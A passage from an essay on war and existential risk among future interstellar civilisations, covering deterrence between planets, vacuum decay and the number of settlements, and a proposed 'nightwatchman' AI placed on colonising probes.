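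That reply is right about targets on predictable courses, but a delay of years protects those that change course. Torres's argument also depends on how well settlements can survive an attack. Without a government, settlers may well distrust one another, but distrust gives them a reason to strike first only if the strike would make them safer. The same article raises doubts about trade as a remedy. Economic ties may promote peace, but they also give states something to fight about. Bolivia and Bhutan, which have few such ties, have little reason to go to war.

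The astrobiologist Charles Cockell is more hopeful. He thinks mutual vulnerability could keep the peace between planets as it has between nuclear powers, according to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare*. A large enough hole in a colony's dome would kill thousands, and until Mars has a breathable atmosphere, any colony there would be too fragile to start a war. Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter have pointed out that Earth is vulnerable too, because its strong gravity accelerates anything that falls on it. An object falling from far away reaches Earth at 11.2 km/s or more and Mars at 5 km/s or more, so the fall to Earth gives it about five times as much energy.

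But vulnerability keeps the peace only if each side can still retaliate after being hit. If one attack on its domes would destroy a colony, Earth need not fear reprisal, and an armed colony has a reason to strike before it loses its weapons. Cockell's peace would therefore require both sides to have forces that could survive a first strike, such as weapons buried deep underground or scattered through the asteroid belt. *Nautilus* also suggests that a war between planets would be more likely to involve cutting off supplies, bombing cargo ships and jamming radio signals than a single decisive attack. Such a war could kill many people in colonies that import essentials, but it would leave time to negotiate.

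Civilisations 10 light years apart may be in the worst position, because they are too far apart to verify promises but too close for movement to give much protection. They would wait 20 years for each answer, and an attacker with a star's full output could sweep the area around a moving target in weeks. Earth and Mars, by contrast, could exchange inspectors and argue almost in real time.

### Destruction that spreads by itself

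Even perfect dispersal would not protect a civilisation from some disasters. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists several that might destroy a whole galactic civilisation, including the self-replicating hunters already discussed. The most extreme is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower one. The region would then expand at almost the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Nobody could see it coming, and no shield or change of course would help.

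Nobody knows whether this can happen. Stone guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance that it is physically possible, and a 20 per cent chance for strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. In a later post, Stone puts the chance that any galaxy-ending danger is real at between 20 and 70 per cent "depending on the day". In *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?* (1983), Piet Hut and Martin Rees observed that cosmic rays have long collided at far higher energies than particle accelerators reach, without destroying the universe. This is reassuring about present experiments, but less so about a civilisation that deliberately concentrated the energy of a star, which Stone thinks vacuum decay might require.

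With dangers like this, every new settlement is another place where somebody could start the disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, notes that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. The table compares this risk with the local disasters that dispersal guards against, assuming that in any century each system has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wiped out locally and a one in a billion chance of triggering vacuum decay.

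| Settled systems | Chance that local disasters destroy them all in a century | Chance that one of them triggers vacuum decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 million | effectively zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | 63% |

With these invented figures, the total risk is lowest at five systems. The best number could be far higher if triggering vacuum decay took a whole galaxy's energy, and it would have no upper limit if there were no such danger. Stone likewise expects safety to improve with the first settlements and then decline as their number grows.

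The risk of vacuum decay brings back a motive for striking first that dispersal had mostly removed. A civilisation spread over a billion habitats would lose little in an ordinary attack, but in vacuum decay L is again everything it has. It might fear even a friendly neighbour that ran careless experiments. But striking that neighbour would help only if few others could make the same mistake. If 1,000 civilisations are equally likely to trigger the disaster, destroying one removes a thousandth of the danger, and the attacker still risks reprisal. Threatening punishment also won't deter anyone willing to die. Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately ending a galaxy would be to stop suffering on an enormous scale.

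A reply posted under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at close to light speed could put some survivors permanently out of reach. Speed alone would only delay the end. A disaster spreading at light speed would take 100,000 years to catch a probe that had a head start of 1,000 light years and travelled at 99 per cent of light speed. The reply's stronger argument is that the expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies completely. Survivors in groups the disaster could no longer reach would be safe, though everyone nearer would still be lost.

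Another reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that most galaxy-scale disasters either leave room for a defence or depend on doubtful physics. Stone has moved partly towards this view. The 2025 post predicted that attackers would have the advantage in wars between star systems, but the later one leans towards defence. Stone also now thinks that advanced civilisations might agree on not destroying the universe, even if they agreed on little else. But if there are billions of independent civilisations, a single one that disagreed could be enough to destroy it.

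### When defence protects the wrong civilisation

Strong defence makes even justified conquest difficult. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups that happened to be most powerful when settlement began would hold most of the resources from then on, and an auction would give the richest groups the same lasting hold.

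Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how a well-defended civilisation could with impunity create suffering on an astronomical scale, waste resources in a race to claim more stars, or run experiments that could destroy everyone. Its neighbours might be unable to stop it, and news of its actions could take millions of years to reach them.

The better dispersal protects a civilisation later on, the more it also tempts others to attack early. If the established state in the earlier example had no chance of winning a later war, the most it could expect from peace would fall from 47 to 20. Likewise, a civilisation that believed its young neighbour would one day do terrible things would know that it had to act before the neighbour dispersed.

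Forethought proposes putting a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", on every probe that leaves the solar system. It would stay more powerful than the colony the probe founded, and would stop the colonists from seizing other people's star systems, creating mass suffering or endangering the universe. Any later probe would also have to carry a copy. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts, so it might solve the commitment problem by holding a growing colony to promises the colony made while it was weak.

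Forethought acknowledges that the proposal has serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules might last for ever, and enforcing even good ones would require extensive surveillance. If every nightwatchman were identical, one fault could endanger all the colonies, but using more designs would make it more likely that one of them failed. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Even a perfect nightwatchman could restrain only the colonies whose founders had installed it. Aliens 200 light years away would not have a nightwatchman, and could not easily check that humanity's was working.
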